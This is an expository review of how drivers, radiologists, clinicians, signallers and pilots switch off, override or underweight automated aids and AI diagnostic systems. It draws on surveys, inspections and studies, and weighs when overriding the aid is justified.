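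Drivers are more likely to leave lane systems on when they have to use a menu to turn them off. In 2016, nearly all the systems had an off button. The exception was the Volvo XC90, which required several steps in a menu, and the system was on in 86% of XC90s. By 2023, about half the cars had menus, and lane systems were on in 93% of those, compared with 81% of cars with a button. Systems with menus were still 15% more likely to be on after adjusting for the car's make, age and mileage, among other things.

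Putting an aid's off switch in a menu can keep the aid on even if drivers dislike it. A driver who is annoyed on a narrow road can press a button at once, but may have forgotten the annoyance by the time it is safe to search through a menu. If owners are content with the aid, a button doesn't reduce its use much. Among 452 Mazdas with a button that switched the lane system off until the driver pressed it again, the system was on in 99%.

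Factory settings also affect the figures, as speed warnings show. The visual warning was on in 70% of the cars that had one, but the audible warning was on in only 14% of those that had one. One Mazda model leaves the factory with both off, according to its manual, and only 22% of Mazdas had the visual warning on and 2% the audible one. According to Honda's manuals, the visual warning is on by default in most of the models in the study, and it was on in 78% of those Hondas. Owners probably never changed some of these settings.

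In a separate IIHS survey, more than 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible speed warning on if their car had one. The gap between that figure and 14% might mean that people are poor at predicting what they will tolerate, or only that few owners look for a warning that is off by default. The survey and the inspection covered different people, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

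Cars with the lane system on were also nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on as cars with it off, even after adjusting for make. Owners may judge the car's electronics as a whole instead of aid by aid, which Lee and See call low specificity. But the same pattern would appear if some owners never opened the settings menu.

### What drivers report

Surveys suggest that drivers switch aids off far more than this. In January 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners, and 54% said they turned off one or more of five aids at least some of the time. The shares were 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane-keeping, 34% for automatic emergency braking, 32% for attention monitoring and 30% for blind-spot monitoring.

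Press reports of an Australian survey differ on who ran it, how many people answered and what they said. Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch* reports that the Monash University Accident Research Centre surveyed more than 500 drivers, that 20% of them had switched aids off, and that 41% of those who had done so distrusted the technology. Smy's *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows* gives the sample as more than 480,000 insurance claimants.

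The original is by the insurer AAMI, which published *Car safety features giving Aussie drivers the ick* (2025) and a breakdown by state. For AAMI, a research firm asked 2,007 drivers whether they had "ever dialled down or turned off any safety features", and 18% said yes, which AAMI rounded up to one in five. The 480,000 are insurance claims that AAMI analysed separately. AAMI's documents don't mention Monash. Only 13% of the drivers who had switched something off gave distrust as a reason.

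Smy also compares the 34% of British drivers who turn off emergency braking with 16% of Australians. But the 16% is a share of the Australians who had switched something off, so it is about 3% of all the drivers in the survey.

A newer Australian survey may describe the same behaviour as AAMI's, although its figure is higher. According to Hines, in *New IAG study*, the insurer IAG and Queensland University of Technology found that 60% of 2,024 drivers switched aids off. All of them drove cars with the aids, whereas AAMI surveyed car drivers in general. If 30% of AAMI's drivers had such a car, then the 18% of its whole sample who switched aids off would be 60% of those who had aids to switch off. A 30% share is plausible, since Hines cites a projection that about 40% of Australian vehicles will have these aids by 2031.

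Professional drivers report much the same. The German Road Safety Council's magazine, DVR Report (2026), describes a survey of 507 truck drivers that the council commissioned. In it, 59% said they switched aids off at least some of the time, which trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* divides into 19% who did so frequently and 40% occasionally. The European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) gives figures of 56% for lane-keeping and 5% for emergency braking. If only 19% switch any aid off frequently, most of the 56% presumably switch lane-keeping off occasionally, although the German council says drivers do so "regularly".

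| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | UK car owners | Turning off any of five aids at least some of the time | 54% |
| AAMI | Australian drivers, whatever their car | Ever turning off or dialling down any safety feature | 18% |
| IAG, in Hines | Australian drivers of cars with the aids | Switching aids off | 60% |
| DVR | German truck drivers | Switching aids off at least occasionally | 59% |

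Some respondents may not have known what they had switched off. Only 36% of drivers were certain which safety features their car had, according to *Research finds drivers are switching off vital safety features in their car*, from the British road safety charity Brake. Someone who had muted a collision warning could easily report having turned off emergency braking.

### "Ever switched off" and "off when inspected"

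An inspection and a survey measure different quantities, and they would give different answers even if every driver had a perfect memory. If an inspector arrives at a random moment, then

share off when inspected = share who ever switch it off × average share of their trips made with it off

Suppose 60% of drivers in one town switch off the lane-keeping aid on one trip in ten, when they take a narrow road. A survey will find that 60% have switched it off, but an inspector will find it off in 6% of cars. In a second town, 15% of drivers have switched it off for good, so the survey and the inspector will both report 15%. The survey figure is four times higher in the first town, even though drivers in the second make two and a half times as many trips without the aid.

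The finding that 42% of British owners sometimes turn off lane-keeping is consistent with inspectors finding it off in 13% of American cars. Assuming drivers in the two countries behave alike, which nobody has shown, both figures would be right if the owners who turn it off did so for about a third of their driving. The IAG survey found direct evidence of such mixed use, since 57% of drivers used their aids regularly and 60% switched them off, which means at least 17% did both.

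The inspector's figure is more relevant to crash prevention, because an aid protects people only on trips when it is on. But inspections miss some cases where drivers switch aids off. Some Mazdas have a button that turns the aids off for a single trip. Cox and colleagues recorded the permanent setting instead, so they would have counted a driver who pressed that button every morning as a user. Their sample also came from a largely urban area with above-average incomes. Drivers who spend more time on narrow country roads might make different choices.

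Neither figure shows whether a driver was wrong to switch the aid off. The 60 drivers in the first town may be using it well if it does steer badly on narrow roads. Those who switched it off for good are much more likely to be underusing it, because they also go without it on motorways.

### The reasons drivers give

Of AAMI's drivers who had switched off an aid, 69% said it was annoying, distracting or too sensitive, 23% said they didn't need it and 13% said they didn't trust it. Some gave more than one reason. Reasons also depend on the aid. In the Which? survey, half of those who turned off lane-keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting, while most who turned off speed assistance felt they didn't need it.

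Eileen, a 75-year-old driver, told Which? that her car steered against her when she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars, and that it gave the limit in a 30 mph zone as 80 mph. It terrified her to feel the wheel "suddenly spin". She had more reason to switch the aid off than a driver who gives up after one bad correction, because she had seen the fault many times on her usual roads.

Lee and Moray's model, in which operators weigh trust in the aid against confidence in themselves, covers two of the three reasons in AAMI's survey. Some drivers don't trust the aid, and others are confident enough in their own driving to feel they don't need it. The model doesn't cover the third reason, annoyance. A driver may believe that the aid would outperform them in an emergency and still find the daily beeping unbearable. Almost 80% of the German truck drivers considered their aids useful, yet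 53% felt bothered or distracted by warnings, interventions or false alarms.

AAMI's published answers don't include a reason like "I don't use it well". Researchers can't use surveys that omit this reason to measure how often drivers doubt their own ability to work with an aid, which is the part of first-person trust they know least about.

Trust plays a much larger role in the IAG study than in AAMI's figures. Drivers with high trust were twice as likely to use their aids regularly, according to Hines. Both results can be true, because a driver who complains about constant false alarms may also have lost trust as a result. Regular use may also build trust, so the link doesn't show that raising trust would increase use.

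Both the IAG researchers and the German council recommend training. About 32% of the truck drivers had received no instruction in using their aids, and 45% had only picked up tips from colleagues, according to trans.info. In the IAG study, 50 people tried six aids on a supervised drive. Afterwards, the number who saw no barriers to using them rose from four to nine, while the other 41 still saw at least one. Training can help drivers understand why an aid moves the steering wheel, but it can't fix technical errors such as misread speed signs.

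### Owners who misunderstand their steering system

Partial automation raises a different problem. Owners have to turn it on for each use, and they may not know whether their system stays on while they steer (a "cooperative" system) or switches off.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners who used such systems. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while Tesla's and General Motors' (GM's) were not. The researchers showed the owners a video of a car moving from one side of its lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond. Most owners in each of the four groups thought it would stay on.

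Most Tesla and GM owners were therefore wrong about a system they used regularly. If one of them moves over to give a lorry more room, the lane centring switches off, but the driver believes it is still helping to steer and may relax their grip once past the lorry. Owners were also confused about hands-free driving. GM's and Ford's systems allow it for long periods on some roads, but 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought theirs didn't. Among Tesla owners, 45% thought they could take their hands off for 30 seconds or more, which Tesla's system didn't permit.

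The owners then watched videos of their own make of car driving itself along a motorway. In the most hazardous one, a pickup towing a trailer swerved in and out of the next lane and then stayed close to the line as the car overtook it. The researchers asked what the owners would do if they let the system carry out the overtaking:

| Answer | Tesla | GM | Ford (cooperative) | Nissan (cooperative) |
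|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to one side of the lane | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Steer to stay in the centre | 50% | 47% | 38% | 46% |
| Not steer at all | 17% | 19% | 18% | 12% |
| Keep both hands on the wheel | 75% | 74% | 73% | 80% |
| Keep no hands on the wheel | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

Mueller and colleagues found that owners of cooperative systems were 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side, after adjusting for what people said they would do without the system. They were also 48% less likely to say they would have their hands off the wheel, after adjusting for how often they normally drove hands-free. On an empty road, the two types of owner hardly differed in how they used their hands.

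Owners of all four makes had broadly similar beliefs about how their system responds to steering, so those beliefs probably don't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that owners respond to how the car behaves without being able to describe it. A driver whose system stays on during small steering corrections may get into the habit of making them, while one whose system disengages each time may learn not to.

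The evidence for this is modest. There were only two makes of each type, so any other difference between their owners could have produced the result. People also watched a video at home and said what they would do, rather than driving. Many drivers in the test-track study by Victor and colleagues watched an obstacle come closer and still didn't act in time.

In each group, between 13% and 18% of owners preferred to be involved in the steering, and about two-thirds or more preferred to let the system handle it.

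### Which aids prevent crashes

The case for leaving an aid on depends on what it prevents, and the evidence is strongest for automatic emergency braking. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of carmakers and the American government's road safety agency, compared cars with and without various aids in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). According to MITRE, which published the study, cars with emergency braking had up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes involving injury, and the newest models, from 2021 to 2023, did best. Smy reports that earlier PARTS research found a 46% reduction in rear-end crashes of all kinds.

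Estimates for lane-keeping aids vary much more:

- Cox and colleagues cite reductions of 3% to 11% in lane-departure crashes for systems that only warn, and slightly larger ones for systems that steer.
- Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, cite an international study in which lane-keeping had the largest effect of any aid, a 19.1% lower crash rate.
- The IAG study found up to 40% fewer sideswipe collisions in Australian police data.
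- IIHS found no significant effect from lane departure prevention on its own in the Nissan and BMW models it studied.

These studies covered different cars and different kinds of crash, and an "up to" figure is the best of several results. Some of the variation may also arise because drivers switch the aids off. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* explains that PARTS researchers knew whether the maker had fitted an aid, but not whether it was on when the car crashed, so their comparison includes owners who had switched it off. If cars with a lane-keeping aid have 10% fewer lane-departure crashes, half their owners keep it off, and both groups of owners are equally careful, the aid must prevent about 20% of such crashes when it is on. For emergency braking, which nearly everyone leaves on, the correction is small.

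MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found that cars with lane aids made up a larger share of crashes in which a single vehicle left the road when the driver was older, or when the road had three lanes or at least five. The aids may work less well in these cases, or drivers may be more likely to have them switched off. Researchers can't tell which without a record of whether the aids were on.

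There is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond what emergency braking and other warning systems already prevent. IIHS (2024) describes a study by Jessica Cicchino of police-reported crashes in 17 American states. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash avoidance aids, rear-end crash rates were:

- 49% lower with a collision warning and emergency braking
- 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead
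- 62% lower with partial automation

Each addition appeared to help, but the extra benefit from partial automation was just as large on slower roads, where drivers seldom use it and it often can't centre the car at all. Cicchino found that the difference was greatest in the dark and that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, so the headlights may explain some of the difference. In BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

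These cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. For now, a driver who leaves partial automation off but keeps emergency braking on gives up convenience, with no clear loss of safety. Adaptive cruise control may even increase risk. Haghani and colleagues cite an 8% higher crash rate with it, possibly because drivers rely on it too much or pay less attention. Surveys that count switching it off as refusing a safety feature overstate how reckless drivers are.

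### How much protection is lost

Lane systems could address as many as 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles, according to IIHS. Suppose that every car had one, that it worked perfectly whenever it was on, and that people who switched it off were at the same risk as everyone else. The share of fatal crashes it could prevent would then be 23% multiplied by the share of cars with it on:

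| Share of cars with the system on | Where the figure comes from | Most it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | Any lane function, 2016 | 12% of fatal crashes |
| 76% | Steering function, 2023 | 17% |
| 87% | Any lane function, 2023 | 20% |

The middle row is the most useful for today's cars, because a warning can't help a driver who is unable to respond. IIHS reports that incapacitation, such as falling asleep or becoming ill, plays a role in a third of lane-drift crashes. Among makes other than Mazda and Volvo, 49% of cars had steering on, and using that figure lowers the limit to about 11%.

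The 17% limit assumes that the 24% of drivers who had the steering aid off were as likely as the others to have such a crash, which is doubtful. The limit would be 14% if they were twice as likely, and higher than 17% if they were unusually careful drivers.

It is even more doubtful that the aid works perfectly. Which? quotes European Commission figures suggesting that lane-keeping could reduce injuries from lane-departure crashes by 20% to 30%. If the steering function prevented 25% of the relevant fatal crashes when on, at 76% use it would prevent about 4% of all fatal crashes. Persuading every remaining driver to turn it on would raise that to about 6%, but doubling the aid's effectiveness would raise it to about 9%. Carmakers could therefore prevent more fatal crashes by improving the aid than by persuading the last quarter of drivers to use it, and a better aid might persuade some of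 them anyway.

By the IAG study's estimate, driver assistance (ADAS) would prevent 7,850 of Australia's roughly 40,000 serious road casualties each year if every vehicle had it and every driver used it. Hines reports that these casualties would be preventable "if drivers kept ADAS on", but most of the gain would probably come from fitting the aids to cars that lack them.

### Switching aids back on at every start

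European law prevents owners from permanently switching off some safety aids in new cars. Passingham, in *Is technology ruining new cars?*, explains that new cars in the EU must have speed assistance, drowsiness warnings, emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping, and all four must be on whenever the car starts. According to a government reply to the Austrian Parliament (2026), drivers must be able to switch speed assistance off. Carmakers may also let them switch off emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping, but only through a series of steps.

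In a car built to these rules, if a driver turned off lane-keeping after passing a cyclist, it would have been back on the next morning and still on when the driver used the motorway weeks later. The decision models supported refusing an aid for one journey but seldom permanently, and the law makes almost the same distinction.

Having to go through the steps on every trip burdens drivers whose aid works badly on their usual roads. Someone who makes two trips a day would have to do it about 730 times a year. Many would presumably learn to do it without thinking, and would then switch the aid off on motorways too. Passingham notes that in many cars, turning off ordinary lane-keeping, which steers the car back towards the centre, also turns off the emergency function. A driver with good reason to distrust only one of them then has to act as though they distrusted both.

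In the United States, where the European rules don't apply, carmakers have moved the same way, at least on emergency braking. Most carmakers in the IIHS study now turn it on at every start or don't let owners turn it off. This is easier to defend for an aid that rarely acts than for one that tugs at the wheel every day.

### Rating cars for intrusive aids

Consumer ratings have encouraged some of the behaviour that drivers complain about in these aids. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating organisation, gives points for aids that the law doesn't require, and a car loses points if lane-keeping isn't on by default. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, complained in 2023 that carmakers "went for it just to get the points" instead of building good systems. Its technical director, Richard Schram, told Passingham that some lane-keeping systems were "overly aggressive" and created additional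 risks.

Insurers add to the pressure. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, said that his organisation looks for the safest car to insure, which can conflict with having the fewest false interventions. By his account, an aid that intervenes sooner is more insurable but also more annoying. That seems to contradict the IIHS finding that owners more often kept lane systems switched on if they steered earlier. The explanation may be that early, gentle steering can feel helpful, while an early beep is just another alert.

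A test that doesn't account for annoyance can give a higher score to an aid that prevents fewer crashes. Suppose an aggressive aid prevents 30% of lane-departure crashes when it is on, but drivers leave it on for only half their trips. A gentler aid prevents 20%, and drivers leave it on for 90% of their trips. The aggressive aid would score higher on a test track, but on the road it would prevent 15% of these crashes, compared with 18% for the gentler one.

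Euro NCAP planned to address this from January 2026 by adding a substantial drive on real roads to its tests and taking driver-friendliness into account. Haghani and colleagues report that tests by ANCAP, Euro NCAP's Australasian counterpart, found that lane-keeping aids in some vehicles steered abruptly or jerkily and were hard for drivers to override. A car can earn a high rating despite such problems. The Leapmotor C10 has five stars from ANCAP, but Smy reports that its maker recalibrated some of the aids after customers and journalists complained that they were too sensitive.

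A professional tester on a planned route can notice jerky steering but cannot tell whether an owner will still tolerate it after six months. To find out, rating organisations would need records of when owners switch each aid off. These records matter more under default-on rules, because an inspector who starts the car will always find the aid on, even if the owner usually switches it off.

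## Overrides by clinicians, pilots and railway staff

Radiologists, airline pilots and railway signallers train for years and answer to an employer, whereas many drivers get no training with their car's aids and nobody checks how they use them. If ignorance or indifference caused most disuse, these professionals should show little of it. They rarely switch an aid off permanently, but they often override it in particular cases, and some do so far more than colleagues with the same job and system.

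### Two mistakes in reading chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI system's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

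The radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, studied its output for 50 example patients, and had to answer questions correctly before they could start. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

Even so, seeing the AI's predictions didn't make their estimates more accurate on average, though it moved them about 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their errors by 4%.

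To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two sources. In outline,

log odds of disease = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. Taking logarithms lets separate pieces of evidence be added. For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and "evidence from the AI" means only what the AI adds to the reader's own information.

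The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight (b = 0.26, d = 0.88), and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues analysed this kind of double-counting in theory.

Underweighting alone can't explain the lack of improvement. A radiologist who only underweights the AI adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so they still improve, though less than they could. Treating the AI as independent can make them adjust in the wrong direction.

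Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 10% chance that the patient has it, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is above the 15% average, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will raise their own, to 21% if they give it full weight. But both estimates draw on the same shadow. If the AI's estimate is usually 40% when this radiologist's is 10%, then 30% is lower than expected, and the radiologist should go below 10%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would instead go up to about 15%. Underweighting the AI limits the error in this case, and persuading the radiologist to trust it more would make the error worse.

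The researchers sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 percentage points smaller |
| Moves the right way, but further than it should | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

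Weighted by their share of the readings, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel out.

Fear of blame doesn't explain the pattern well. Radiologists who worried about being sued for a missed disease might raise their estimates on the AI's advice but never lower them. Yet when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates on average and became more accurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

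*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people give too little weight to an AI's recommendation when they revise their beliefs. The size of the problem varies between people, though. In the X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain.

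### Five years with a blood-clot detector

Unlike the X-ray experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) shows what happens when radiologists use the same AI for years on their own patients. It followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stabilised.

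The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have slipped into deferring to the AI. The rejection rate fits both explanations. Suppose that one scan in five shows a clot, and that the AI catches 88% of clots and wrongly flags 14% of healthy scans, both averages for such systems in earlier research. Then 39% of its flags are false, and radiologists who reject only 12% of flags are accepting far too many. If the AI instead wrongly flags 3% of healthy scans, 12% of its flags are false, and rejecting 12% is the right number, provided the radiologists reject the false ones.

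Patient death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced. This is somewhat reassuring, but most scans involved no disagreement, so a few bad decisions would barely affect the overall rate.

After the AI had been in use for five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Their experience had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI.

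The researchers also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this for about 26% of alerts agreed with the AI on 91% of the clots it flagged. Agreement was 81% both among those who hardly ever looked (8% of alerts) and among those who looked most (45%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hardly ever looked were bypassing the AI, while those who looked most were checking it closely. A manager who saw only the agreement rates could not tell these two groups apart.

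### A second look at mammograms

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI system. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist had therefore formed an opinion before seeing the AI's advice.

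| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Examinations that at least one radiologist read with the AI | 260,739 |
| AI considered the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman returned for further tests | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, for a total of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. Sixty-one were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous, so finding it doesn't always help the woman.

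Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer. If the share were 19%, as among the accepted alerts, the radiologists would have missed about 220 cancers. That figure is probably too high, because they presumably accepted the alerts that looked most convincing. If the share were 2%, they would have missed about 23. The researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

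Radiologists also overrode the AI when it tagged examinations as normal. They sent 8,032 of these 154,891 examinations to a conference of colleagues, and the conferences recalled 1,905 women. The radiologists were right to disregard the AI for the 20 women who had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with more than one for every three recalls that followed an accepted safety-net alert.

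Some radiologists avoided the AI for reasons that had little to do with trust. They used the AI's viewing software to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom or made it easier to share annotations with colleagues. The AI classified 3,140 of the examinations that nobody read with it as highly suspicious. If 56% of these would have produced an alert, as in the AI group, about 1,770 alerts never appeared, which is more than the radiologists rejected.

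Even so, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, after the researchers adjusted for how the radiologists chose their software. They didn't recall more women with the AI.

### Checking overrides against what happened later

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had the follow-up that PRAIM still lacks. The study used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and 39 months of medical records. An AI replaced the second human reader. Pairs of readers then made the final decision in a step called arbitration, which one centre used only for disagreements and the other for every recommended recall.

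Based on the study's percentages, arbitration cancelled about 3,860 recalls of women who didn't have cancer and about 117 of women who had it or developed it by the next screening round. By that count, about 97% of the readers' overrides were correct. Whether the overrides were worthwhile overall depends on whether finding one cancer earlier justifies about 33 unnecessary recalls.

The AI had recommended recall in 93 of the cases where arbitration overruled a recall that would have caught a cancer. The original screening detected 13 of those cancers. Another 28 were found between screening rounds, and 52 at the next round. Before arbitration, the AI and its human partner had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between rounds, about twice as many as two human readers. Arbitration reduced this to 9%, close to the 6% human readers achieved, so most of the AI's advantage on these cancers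 disappeared.

But many of these overrides were understandable. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who checked the marked area could correctly find nothing there and still miss the cancer. Many readers also had earlier mammograms to compare, and in about two-thirds of those cases they said the earlier images had changed their decision.

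AI can improve screening even if radiologists make imperfect use of its advice. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of 105,934 women. Cancers appeared between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, and the trial established that the AI-supported method was no worse. Eisemann and colleagues explain that in this trial, known as MASAI, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination. Part of the benefit therefore didn't depend on radiologists changing their diagnoses.

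### Alerts that hospital staff stop answering

A radiologist who gets a safety-net alert already has the image open, whereas ward staff get many alerts while doing something else. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less as the number of alerts grows, especially if most turn out to be useless.

Response rates to sepsis alerts vary widely. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that requires antibiotics quickly, so many hospitals use software that looks for early signs of it in patients' records. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major American health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used model made by the records company Epic. By contrast, clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, and confirmed 38%, according to Mayo Clinic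 Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* quotes the TREWS researchers as saying that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts.

A doctor who examines the patient and then dismisses a TREWS alert has used the system as intended. Only the alerts that nobody evaluated were cases of non-compliance, so an organisation that counted every unconfirmed alert as non-compliance would greatly overstate the problem.

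Staff had some excuse for ignoring Epic's alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in an independent test the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were true. Doctors may also have already suspected sepsis in many of the cases it correctly flagged. The model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when researchers used data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

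Still, a 12% chance of sepsis easily justifies a check that takes a minute, unless dozens of such checks a day keep the doctor from other sick patients. The 13% response rate is close to the 12% of alerts that were true, which resembles the probability matching that Bliss and colleagues found in students. But the two figures come from different hospitals, so the match may be a coincidence.

TREWS's developers worked closely with nurses and intensive care doctors. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, this was a major reason TREWS was better received, but the two systems also differed in their data, their definition of sepsis and their support from hospitals.

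Among more than 6,800 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about 19% in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. The researchers call this an association. A clinician may be slow to confirm an alert because the ward is overstretched or because the patient's illness is hard to recognise, and either could increase the risk of death even if the alert made no difference.

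Studies that compare care with and without alerts avoid that problem. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. However, only three of the 11 studies in that review measured treatment or patient outcomes after a hospital introduced the alerts, while the rest tested only the model's accuracy.

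### When a doctor is right to override

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the warnings, and expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

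Reviewers usually judge an override by whether a competent colleague with the same information would have done the same. A doctor might override a warning about taking two drugs together because the patient has done so for years without trouble, or because the alternative is more dangerous. A reviewer can check these reasons against the patient's notes, ideally without knowing the outcome, because a bad one can make a reasonable decision look careless.

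In a 2018 study, Wong and colleagues applied such a test to about 2,400 overrides in intensive care and judged 82% of them appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of the appropriate ones, so the reviewers' judgements identified riskier decisions. But appropriate overrides were so much more common that they still preceded about two-fifths of the harm. A hospital that investigated only overrides that were followed by harm would blame many doctors who had decided sensibly.

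The London mammography study assessed overrides by their outcomes. This works across thousands of decisions, because good and bad luck average out, but it is a poor way to judge a reader's decision about one woman.

### Railway signallers who step in

Signallers in Britain have worked for decades with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets the route for each train according to the timetable and decides which late trains go first. Signallers watch it and can intervene at any time. ARS is mainly an aid to punctuality, but signallers supervise it much as operators supervise safety automation.

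In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 experienced signallers at work, recording what each was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. Only one chose not to use ARS. The others let it run and stepped in briefly, by setting a route before ARS did or by blocking it on one stretch of track. They spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening, and this varied widely even between people working at the same desk at the same time of day with almost identical traffic.

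The signallers agreed that ARS works well in normal conditions and badly during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Those who intervened little were more likely to say that they trusted it and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Their ratings of its competence didn't differ from those of signallers who intervened a lot. Laboratory studies usually find that competence matters most, but everyone in this study already knew from years of experience how competent ARS was. However, ARS doesn't show signallers which route it is about to set.

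The study is small, however. Balfe and colleagues compared 19 questionnaire answers across three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons in all. They found nine significant differences, where chance alone would produce about three. The signallers also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether those ratings were accurate.

Balfe and colleagues call these interventions disuse, but they didn't measure delays, so they can't show that the trains would have run better if the signallers hadn't intervened. A signaller who steps in early to stop two late trains from blocking each other is using the system well.

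### Pilots who distrust on purpose

Some pilots treat distrust as part of the job. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. One wrote, "I use automation but I don't trust it." Others said they treated it like a student pilot or a bad co-pilot, read its settings aloud, or assumed it would fail to level off at the right altitude. About 85% flew by hand as much as weather and tiredness allowed, many to keep up their skills.

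For these pilots, low trust led to closer supervision of the automation rather than disuse. Hand-flying in good weather may also prepare them for autopilot failure by maintaining the skills that Bainbridge worried would fade without practice. But the pilots were describing their own behavior, and several complained that their colleagues hardly checked the automation.

Pilots have very little time to check instructions from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). This cockpit aid tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision may be less than about half a minute away, issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The system is designed on the assumption that pilots will begin to respond within five seconds.

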